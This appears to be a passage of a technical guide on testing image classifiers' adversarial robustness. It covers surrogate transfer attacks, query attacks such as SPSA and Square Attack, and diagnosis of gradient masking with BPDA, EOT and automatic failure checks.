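| GFY | 5.5% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 17.9% |
| GBY | 8.9% | 68.5% | 48.7% | 21.4% |

Li and colleagues concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the models' robustness, since direct PGD beat transfer from both kinds of surrogate by about 20 points or more. SPSA, a query attack, also did much worse than PGD. But the last column suggests that the convolutional surrogates were a bad match. Perturbations from another generative classifier were far more effective, even though it wasn't trained to imitate the target.

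With the better surrogate, direct PGD is still the stronger attack on three of the four models, but on GBZ the two attacks are nearly level. The 28.6% counts only perturbations that had already fooled GFZ. Over all images it would be between 26% and 34%, so the transfer attack isn't clearly stronger. The result does suggest that direct PGD was weak on GBZ, and a direct attack with momentum confirms this by cutting the model's accuracy to 5.0%. An evaluator who had used only the convolutional surrogates would have seen PGD clearly ahead and had no reason to investigate further.

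In the same experiments, DBX, an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer, was a poor surrogate even though it was easy to fool. PGD cut its accuracy to 6.0%, but the perturbations that fooled it left each of the other six models with at least 90% accuracy. Success on a surrogate therefore doesn't show that the perturbations will work on other models.

### Momentum, input diversity and ensembles

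Attacks with many steps often transfer worse than FGSM, as Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet, because they can exploit details of the surrogate that other models don't share. Several techniques reduce this problem.

Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. If g_t is the surrogate's gradient at step t, the attack keeps a running direction m_t:

$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

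The attack is ordinary PGD when μ = 0. Setting μ = 1 weights all past gradients equally, so a direction that appears only once has little influence. Li and colleagues used μ = 1 on the surrogates they had trained on labels. Momentum lowered the generative classifiers' accuracy by 7 to 11 points more than PGD did on MNIST, but by only 1 to 2 points more on a set of airplane and frog photographs.

Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which makes it less dependent on how the surrogate processes any one of them. A related technique uses small shifts instead.

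An ensemble attack follows the gradient of a weighted sum of several surrogates' losses, Σ w_k J_k(x, y), so it favors perturbations that fool all of them. The evaluator should check that each surrogate contributes. A distilled network would add almost nothing to the gradient, because its softmax saturates. If the attack averaged the logits instead, the distilled network's huge logits would dominate the average.

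These techniques can't make up for a badly matched surrogate. In the *RobustBlack* tests of ordinary surrogates against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, momentum succeeded on 1.68% of images, input diversity on 2.20% and shifts on 2.81%, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84%. Giving the transfer attacks five times as many steps added at most about 3 percentage points. The techniques can even reduce the benefit of a better surrogate. LGV, which continues to train the surrogate to collect many variants of it, gained little from a robust one, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness.

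Published success rates are an unreliable way to choose among transfer attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers, finds no standard framework for evaluating these attacks and warns of unfair comparisons. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the common test, which counts any misclassification at a perturbation budget of 16/255 as a success, can overestimate how well attacks transfer. Many defenses claim robustness only at 4/255 or 8/255, so an evaluator should compare candidate attacks at the defense's own budget.

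### Which surrogates to run first

The following order puts the cheap and easily interpreted surrogates first:

1. Attack the same architecture trained without the defense. If the defense is a preprocessing step, use the classifier behind it.
2. Attack a PGD-trained model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, offers many of these for download. If the defense itself includes adversarial training, run this one first.
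3. Attack an independently trained copy with the defense.
4. Train a surrogate on the defended model's answers, using the full training set and a similar architecture. For an unusual kind of model, such as a generative classifier, add another model of that kind.
5. Combine the surrogates that have produced effective perturbations into an ensemble.

Every attack should use the full perturbation budget, include momentum or input diversity, and aim for confident errors on the surrogate. Once one surrogate produces a clear reversal, the evaluator can stop and look for the cause. If none does, all five steps are worth completing, because failing to find a reversal means more with each additional surrogate tested.

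Each attack also needs a control. The evaluator saves the perturbed images and runs the same files on an undefended model that wasn't used to make them, preferably one with a different architecture from the surrogate. This held-out model should make many more errors on them than on the clean images. If it doesn't, as would have happened with DBX, the perturbations are too weak or too specific to the surrogate, and their failure on the defended model should not count as evidence of robustness.

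The expected success rate depends on the task and the perturbation budget. In the *RobustBlack* tests at 4/255, nearly all attacks using ordinary surrogates fooled an undefended ResNet-50 more than 40% of the time, so a rate of 5% in a similar setting would suggest a fault. Robust surrogates need a different standard, because GHOST fooled the same network only 17.95% of the time when it used one. A held-out PGD-trained model is a better control for robust surrogates.

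A surrogate must pass the control, but passing alone doesn't make the test informative. LGV with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended network and on 2.17% against an adversarially trained one. The first result shows that the perturbations transfer to other ordinary models. The second could mean that the defended model is robust, or that its remaining weaknesses are ones an ordinary surrogate doesn't have. Only a surrogate closer to the defended model can distinguish between these explanations.

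## Running query attacks on the defended model

A query attack searches on the defended model itself, so its failure can't be due to a badly matched surrogate. However, it may need hundreds of model evaluations to obtain the information PGD gets from one gradient. With too few queries, a vulnerable model can look robust.

### SPSA

SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the model's outputs at nearby points, then uses the estimate as PGD would use the real gradient:

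1. Draw m random vectors Δ, each containing +1 or −1 for every pixel value.
2. For each vector, query the model at x + αΔ and x − αΔ, and compute the loss at both points.
3. Combine the differences into an estimate of the gradient.
4. Take a small step along the sign of the estimate, and project the image back into the allowed region.
5. Repeat for T steps.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{J(x+\alpha\Delta_j,\,y) - J(x-\alpha\Delta_j,\,y)}{2\alpha}\;\Delta_j$$

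Each random vector yields only one number, which the formula assigns to every pixel with a plus or a minus sign. Most of that number has nothing to do with any given pixel, and only averaging removes the error. If the loss is close to linear over the distance α and the image has d pixel values, the mean squared length of the estimate is (m + d − 1)/m times that of the true gradient. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is therefore about

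$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d-1}}$$

| Image size | m = 16 | m = 256 | m = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 values | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

A poor gradient estimate can still be useful because the errors at different steps are independent and partly cancel over many steps. But the attack uses 2mT queries per image, where m is the number of vectors per step and T is the number of steps, so 256 vectors and 100 steps require 51,200 queries.

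The distance α determines how far from the current input the attack measures the loss. In the one-pixel example above, gradient attacks on the misleading curve move left, away from the error at +1. With α = 0.2, SPSA compares a loss of 0.1 on the right with 0.3 on the left, gets a slope of −0.5, and also moves left. With α = 1, it compares 2.0 on the right with 0.1 on the left, gets a slope of 0.95, and moves toward the error. On the flat curve, α = 0.2 gives a slope of zero, and α = 1 again gives 0.95.

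A very small α therefore fails in the same way the gradient does. The effect can be large on a defense like thermometer encoding, where the output changes only when a pixel crosses a threshold. With thresholds 0.1 apart and evenly spread pixel values, α = 0.001 crosses a threshold for about 2% of pixels, and α = 0.03 does for about 60%. A large α averages over details that may matter once the attack is close to an error, so it's worth trying several values between 0.001 and ε. The query points may lie outside the perturbation budget as long as the final image doesn't.

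*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) introduced SPSA as a test for defenses and used gradient-free attacks to cut the accuracy of several published defenses to near zero.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient estimate altogether. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if the model becomes less sure of the correct class, and otherwise discards it. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

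1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each color channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random position for a square patch, and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, again with one random sign per color channel.
3. Query the model and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
4. Keep the patch if the margin fell. Otherwise, restore the previous image.
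5. Repeat with smaller and smaller patches until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

The attack keeps nearly every pixel at the edge of its allowed range, so it makes large jumps and never depends on the slope at the original image. In the one-pixel example, it would try +1 almost immediately.

The patches are square because most image classifiers begin with small square filters, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with square patches and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at random positions. Square patches may have less of an advantage on models that don't use small square filters.

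In the ℓ2 version, the pixels share a single budget, so the attack can't push every pixel to its limit. It picks two windows at random, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget on the other.

### Boundary Attack

Some models return only a label, so the attacker can't tell whether a change that leaves the label the same has brought an error closer. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) solves this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong and moving toward the original:

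1. Find a starting image that the model misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph of something else.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged.
3. Take a small step toward the original.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Adjust both step sizes according to how often such steps succeed, and repeat.

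The attack moves the image along the decision boundary toward the point closest to the original. It has no perturbation budget, so the evaluator counts it as a success if the final image is within ε of the original.

The later HopSkipJump attack needs fewer queries. It locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance to the original, then gets the model's labels for many random points nearby to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class.

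Each query to a label-only model yields little information, so these attacks are often weak. RayS, another label-only attack, was the state of the art when Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined its public leaderboard in *RobustBench*. They found that RayS still tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the defenses' original evaluations.

### Saturated scores

Score-based attacks don't need gradients, but they need scores that change with the input, and defensive distillation can make the scores nearly constant. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads the others by about 17. In a network distilled at T = 100, the lead can be near 1,000. If Square Attack uses the probabilities from such a model, the margin is 1 before and after almost every patch, so it doesn't show which patches to keep. SPSA computes the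 same loss at both query points, so its gradient estimate is zero.

Giving the attack the logits solves this, because they don't saturate. Evaluators should do this by default, since they have the model and other defenses can also produce very large logits. On one CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. A decision-based attack works despite saturation, which doesn't change the label.

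| Problem with the model | SPSA | Square Attack | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities round to 0 and 1 | Fails on probabilities, works on logits | Fails on probabilities, works on logits | Works |
| Output changes only at thresholds | Works if α is large enough to cross them | Works | Works |
| Small ripples in the loss | Works if α is larger than the ripples | Works | Works |
| Loss slopes the wrong way over a large region | Often fails | Can jump past it | Can approach from the other side |
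| Model returns only a label | Fails | Fails | Works |

"Works" here means only that this kind of masking doesn't block the attack. The attack may still run out of queries, and randomness in a defense weakens all three attacks.

### The MNIST model under the ℓ2 norm

A model can mask its gradients under one norm but not another. Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST model with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and it has remained robust at that budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack on it 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries per run. The attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time.

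They then attacked the ℓ∞-trained model under the ℓ2 norm, allowing the query attacks up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the model's robust accuracy.

| Attack | ℓ2 budget 2.0 | ℓ2 budget 2.5 | ℓ2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
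| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, a single run of Square Attack beats 100 runs of PGD by more than 33 points. PGD had also improved steadily with more starts, a hint that the gradient was pointing most runs in the wrong direction.

The choice of query attack matters as much as the decision to run one. At a budget of 2.0, an evaluator who picked SignHunter, SimBA or Bandits would have found that PGD did at least as well, even though the model was wrong on more than 80% of images within that budget. SignHunter had almost no chance because it changes every pixel by the same small amount. For an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and 784 pixels, that amount is 2.5/28, or about 0.09, and the model was trained to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel. Square Attack can put much more of the budget into a small area.

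### Other published defenses

Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked two defenses, clean logit pairing, which trains the model to give similar logits to different images, and logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. Earlier work had broken both with PGD, but only by using up to 10,000 random starts. Square Attack needed one run of up to 20,000 queries.

| Model and ℓ∞ budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack |
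|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

"Many starts" means 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Square Attack beats a single PGD run on all four models, but it beats PGD with many starts only on MNIST logit squeezing. These gradients were useful from only a few starting points, which a query attack can reveal with a fraction of the computation that many PGD starts require.

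On the MNIST model from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack also lowered accuracy to 92.58%, slightly below the 93.33% under the best white-box attack. It beat the white-box attacks in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested. Gradient attacks seem to perform poorly on MNIST in general, so a small win for a query attack there is weaker evidence against a particular defense than the same win on CIFAR-10.

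### When SPSA beats FGSM but not PGD

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* compares SPSA with FGSM and PGD on 25 CIFAR-10 models. SPSA used 256 samples and 15 steps, and PGD used 25 steps. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for six of the models, with AutoAttack for reference.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
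| FGSM-trained at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

SPSA beats FGSM by 76 points on the FGSM-trained model, but PGD does just as well with far less computation. SPSA also beats FGSM by 43 points on a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, so comparing SPSA with PGD is more useful.

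The results for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, both published defenses, are more worrying. PGD and SPSA agree to within half a point on each model, but AutoAttack left both at 39.0% accuracy, about 28 and 34 points lower, respectively. Someone who ran only PGD and SPSA might take their agreement as confirmation. SPSA follows an estimate of the same slope that PGD follows, so if that slope is misleading over a distance much longer than α, both attacks go wrong.

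Gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates during training, shows a similar problem. PGD beats SPSA by almost 30 points, as expected on a model without masking, but AutoAttack causes an error on every image. The evaluator should therefore run both a query attack that follows estimated gradients and one that searches differently, such as Square Attack.

The percentages are multiples of 0.5 for most attacks and whole numbers for SPSA, which suggests test sets of about 200 and 100 images. Those are large enough to detect the large gaps here, but too small to interpret the half-point differences between PGD and SPSA.

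### Kernel machines

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to models that aren't neural networks. A kernel machine classifies an image by measuring its similarity to each training image and adding up the weighted results. Evaluating every similarity is slow, so a random feature classifier approximates the sum with a fixed number of random waves. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are two common measures of similarity.

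SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model in the comparison except the random feature classifier with a Laplacian kernel. The other models were kernel machines, neural networks and random feature classifiers with a Gaussian kernel. The table shows a Laplacian random feature classifier with 50,000 features on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters the same size as MNIST digits.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
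|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% |
| 4/255 | 85.84% | 56.25% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% |

At 8/255, the gap is 54.5 points. Yadav and colleagues attribute it to the random waves, whose frequencies, for the Laplacian kernel, come from a distribution that often produces extremely large values. PGD can't recover from the uninformative gradients that result. SPSA probably does better because it compares the outputs at two points a short distance apart. A very fast wave has a steep slope but changes the output little, so its effect on SPSA's estimate is limited.

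SPSA was the strongest attack in this comparison despite a small query budget. At each step it averaged gradient estimates from only 16 random vectors, and for images of this size the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the true gradient. All the attacks used the cross-entropy loss, so part of the gap might disappear with another white-box loss, but a reversal this large makes the PGD figures useless as a measure of robustness.

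The same small budget makes the other results harder to interpret. On KMNIST at 40/255, a full Laplacian kernel machine kept 61.42% accuracy under SPSA and 13.52% under PGD. Yadav and colleagues conclude that models like this one don't mask their gradients. But with so few samples, SPSA might have found fewer errors than PGD even if PGD had missed many.

### AutoAttack's warning

AutoAttack performs part of this test automatically. It runs Square Attack, a query attack, once on each image that survived the gradient attacks, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and colleagues describe a check that prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy to more than 0.2 percentage points below the white-box result. According to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, the automatic checks date from September 2021.

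Square Attack runs only on images that survived the gradient attacks, so the warning is based on errors that all of those attacks missed. It can appear even when the gradient attacks succeed on more images than Square Attack does. The 60 images in 1,000 from the earlier example are 30 times the threshold. On a full test set of 10,000 images, 21 such images are enough to trigger the warning. On a sample of 100, one image is enough, so the warning means little when the sample is small.

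Croce and colleagues added the check because of one CIFAR-10 model, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack lowered the white-box result by more than 10 points, bringing AutoAttack's figure down to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues suspected that this was still too high, so they repeated Square Attack with 30 random restarts, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

After a warning, they advise treating AutoAttack's figure as possibly unreliable and running adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, marks entries that trigger a warning, and its maintainers run further attacks on them and invite others to submit theirs. If an outside attack achieves a lower robust accuracy, the leaderboard reports that figure too. At the paper's publication, the leaderboard had more than 120 evaluations, and only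 the model by Xiao and colleagues had a mark.

That number is low partly because RobustBench's entry rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimization procedure on each input. AutoAttack prints separate warnings when a model breaks these rules. An evaluator who runs AutoAttack on an arbitrary defense should expect warnings more often than on leaderboard models.

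The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning, because 5,000 queries may be too few and Square Attack may fail for reasons unrelated to gradient masking. AutoAttack is still a sensible first step because it needs no tuning.

### How many queries to allow

Published average query counts are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a defended model needs. On three undefended ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images within 10,000 queries, with a median of 1 to 24 queries. On one network, the attack's initial stripes alone were usually enough. The attacks on the defended MNIST models used up to 20,000 queries per run and up to 50 runs, or as many as a million queries per image.

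Average query counts can also make a weak attack look efficient, because they usually leave out the images on which it failed. Under the ℓ2 norm on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

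It is more informative to plot the share of images broken against the number of queries. Suppose direct PGD succeeds on 35% of images, and two query attacks on the same model give these invented results:

| Queries per image | Success of attack A | Success of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 10% | 17% |
| 1,250 | 17% | 23% |
| 2,500 | 24% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 26% |

Both attacks end below PGD, but attack A has gained 7 points with every doubling of the query budget. If that continues, it will overtake PGD before 10,000 queries, so the evaluator can't yet draw a conclusion from it, though a report with only the last row would make the model appear to pass. Attack B has nearly levelled off, so PGD's lead over it is more likely to last.

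A flat curve can also be misleading, because Square Attack shrinks its patches on a schedule that depends on the total query budget. With 10,000 queries, it halves the patch area eight times, the last time at query 8,000, and a smaller budget compresses the same schedule. On an image 224 pixels wide, with the usual starting size, the patches shrink from about 50 pixels across to about 3. The curve may therefore flatten near the end of a run only because the changes have become tiny. The evaluator should start a new run with twice the budget instead of continuing the finished one, or repeat the attack with a different random seed, as in the 30 restarts on the model by Xiao and colleagues.

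For SPSA, the evaluator has to decide how to divide the queries between samples (m) and steps (T). Doubling m makes each step more accurate, and doubling T lets the attack take twice as many steps. If neither lowers robust accuracy further, the next thing to change is α.

The following order keeps the cost manageable:

1. Run the query attack on an undefended model first. If it can't break nearly every image at the chosen budget, the code or the settings need attention.
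2. Run Square Attack on the logits of the defended model with 5,000 queries per image, and plot the curve.
3. Double the budget until doing so breaks almost no new images, then repeat with new random seeds.
4. Add SPSA with several values of α, and a decision-based attack if the scores are saturated or unavailable.

Attacking 1,000 images with 5,000 queries each takes up to 5 million model evaluations. At 2,000 images per second, that is about 42 minutes, or less because the attack stops on each image as soon as it succeeds. Larger query budgets can be limited to the images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack so far, since only those can further reduce the upper bound on robust accuracy.

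## What to do when the black-box attack wins

A reversal shows that the white-box attack missed errors, but not why. The most useful images for diagnosing the cause are those that only the black-box attack broke. Each has a known error within the budget, so the evaluator can see where the white-box attack goes instead. Most of the tests below need only about ten of these images.

### Telling the causes apart

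The table lists the tests in the order to run them, because one fault can hide another. For example, randomness in the defense makes every later measurement noisy.

| Cause | Test that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the defense | Two gradients computed at the same point differ | Average over many random draws |
| Numerical saturation | The cross-entropy gradient is zero, but the gradients of the logits are not | Use a loss computed on the logits |
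| Non-differentiable part | The gradients of the logits are zero too, or the software reports an error | Use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass |
| Bug | The same code fails on an undefended model, or the gradient disagrees with the measured slope | Correct the code, and keep the best image from each run |
| Too few steps or a bad step size | Doubling the steps or changing their size breaks more images | Run longer, or use Auto-PGD |
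| Poor loss | The attack converges, but a different loss breaks images that it missed | Run several losses, and cover every part of the defense |
| Loss surface shaped by training | All the other tests look normal, but PGD succeeds if it starts partway to the black-box example | Use many starts, average over noise, or start from the query attack's best image |

A bug can resemble a misleading loss surface, since in both cases the attack follows a nonzero gradient and gets nowhere. The evaluator can separate them by measuring the slope directly. For a random direction v and a short distance h, a correct gradient satisfies

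$$\frac{J(x+hv,\,y)-J(x-hv,\,y)}{2h} \;\approx\; v\cdot\nabla_x J(x,y)$$

The left side takes two queries. If the two sides don't match on a deterministic model, the code is probably computing the gradient of something other than the complete defended model. An FGSM-trained model should pass this check, because its gradient is correct at the image and is a poor guide to the loss only over longer distances. The distance h must be large enough that rounding error doesn't swamp the difference in loss.

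The evaluator can also use the black-box example to see how the loss changes between the original image x and the adversarial image x + δ, where δ is the perturbation that fooled the model. Computing the loss at x, x + 0.1δ, x + 0.2δ and so on up to x + δ takes 11 queries. The loss may stay flat before it rises, dip first, or jump up and down. The evaluator can then start PGD from x + 0.5δ, or from a point closer to x + δ if that fails. If PGD succeeds from one of these points, the gradients near the adversarial image are sound and the problem is closer to x. If it fails even from x + 0.9δ, the evaluator should look again for a bug or a non-differentiable part.

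To break more images, the evaluator should take those the query attack failed to break and start PGD from the point where that attack came closest to causing an error. That point may already be past the region where the gradients are misleading. Starting PGD from a successful black-box perturbation can't lower the combined robust accuracy, because the evaluator has already counted that image as an error.

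### Replacing or averaging the gradient

For defenses with a non-differentiable part, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the complete defense to compute the model's output, and swaps in a differentiable stand-in only when it computes the gradient. Many preprocessing defenses turn x into an image g(x) that looks much like x, so the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. If f is the classifier behind the preprocessing, this gives

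$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

BPDA preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

For randomized defenses, the repair is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which follows the average gradient over the defense's random choices. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, then

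$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

The attack estimates the right side by averaging a sample of gradients at each step. The random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 10 gradients cut it to about a third and 100 gradients to a tenth.

Averaging a small number of gradients can be enough to attack a randomized defense. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons during classification, and the original paper tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients per step, fixed a division by numbers close to zero, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0% with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.031.

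The attack must keep drawing new random values. Another defense resizes and pads each image at random. Its developers attacked it with a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. With EOT, they reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

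Against some defenses, an attack needs both repairs. Image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images, is both random and non-differentiable. Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA to attack it and a similar defense. The strongest defenses in that family had kept over 60% accuracy in their developers' tests, but the new attacks reduced it to 0%.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

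Pintor and colleagues turned much of this diagnosis into six automatic checks, which they call Indicators of Attack Failure. Each check looks for one kind of trouble on an individual image:

1. Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it.
2. Unstable predictions: the loss changes sharply over a tiny distance.
3. Silent success: the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned an image that isn't one.
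4. Incomplete optimization: the loss was still improving in the last ten steps.
5. Transfer failure: the result fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the complete defense.
6. Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even without a perturbation budget.

For the second check, they compute the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001:

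$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

A value of 0.1 or more triggers the check. The average was 0.0006 for an adversarially trained model, 0.02 for an undefended one and 1.00 for a defense that randomly transforms its input. It was zero for a distilled model, whose loss doesn't change at all, so the second check doesn't flag that model and can't replace the first.

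The evaluator runs the first two checks on ten images before the full attack, because running an attack with useless gradients on the rest would waste time. After making any repairs, the evaluator runs the attack on every image and then does checks three to five. If those checks reveal no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries the unconstrained attack on a small sample.

Pintor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven defenses, with 100 test images for each. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.5 for the distilled MNIST model and 8/255 for the others.

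| Defense | What went wrong | Repair | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | The softmax saturated | Attack the logits | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy loss surface, lost successes, early stop | Average over noise, keep the best image, add steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients, lost successes, early stop | Same three repairs | 32% | 0% |
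| Diverse ensemble | PGD took only 10 steps | Take 100 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector based on local changes in the prediction | PGD used raw gradients, so its steps were tiny | Use the gradient's sign and more steps | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | The attack ignored the compression | BPDA and a loss that rewards confident errors | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Early stop, and the attack got stuck in the "reject" class | More steps and a loss that avoids that class | 75% | 3% |

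No check went off for PGD on two control models, one undefended and one adversarially trained, which kept 0% and 48% accuracy.

The k-winners-take-all defense, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch on a different set of neurons. Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, which helps even though the defense isn't random, because averaging smooths the loss surface. Auto-PGD without averaging left 35% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 28% with the DLR loss. The repaired attack left 9%, and two of the checks still detected problems, so the true accuracy may be lower. This is also the defense that triggered AutoAttack's warning, and repeated runs of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to about the same level as the repaired attack did.

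A loss computed on the logits isn't always the right fix for a white-box attack. Against deep neural rejection, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 20% with the DLR loss and to 2% with cross-entropy. The model tends to give all classes nearly the same score, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small.

Pintor and colleagues argue that their checks find these problems without the computation a black-box attack requires. That is true of the seven defenses they tested, but they chose most of them because earlier work had already shown that the original evaluations were faulty. An FGSM-trained model would probably pass the first two checks, since its gradient is nonzero and its loss is fairly steady over a distance of 0.001. A black-box attack can therefore beat a white-box attack even when no indicator detects a problem, and the loss surface is then the most likely cause.

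### A compression defense with useless gradients

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defenses that compress an image with a neural network, reconstruct it, and pass the reconstruction to an ordinary ImageNet classifier. One compressor, Hyperprior, is designed to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Another, CRDR, has an adjustable setting that favors realistic detail, even if the network has to invent it.

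The table gives robust accuracy for Hyperprior and for CRDR at high realism, both with a ResNet-50 classifier. The transfer attack ran PGD on the classifier without the compressor. One version of BPDA treated the compressor as if it returned the image unchanged, and the other used a U-Net, a type of image-to-image network, trained to imitate the compressor.

| Attack | Hyperprior, 4/255 | Hyperprior, 16/255 | CRDR, 4/255 | CRDR, 16/255 |
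|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 78.73% | 61.72% | 61.72% |
| Direct PGD, 10 steps | 78.84% | 76.94% | 35.88% | 13.93% |
| Transfer from the bare classifier | 48.76% | 6.99% | 59.80% | 52.70% |
| BPDA, image unchanged | 10.94% | 1.96% | 56.36% | 47.10% |
| BPDA with a U-Net | 0.98% | 0.00% | 47.62% | 7.98% |

On Hyperprior, the transfer attack beats direct PGD by 30 points at the smaller budget and 70 at the larger one. Too few steps can't explain this, because accuracy was still 77.84% after 400 steps of PGD at 16/255 on a sample of 5,000 images. When Räber and colleagues replaced the compressor's gradient with random noise, accuracy was 76.58%, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. This control is easy to run and works on any defense.

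BPDA locates the fault more precisely because it changes only how the gradient passes back through the compressor. Its success means that the problem lies in that backward pass. The likely cause is the rounding of the compressed code, since rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere.

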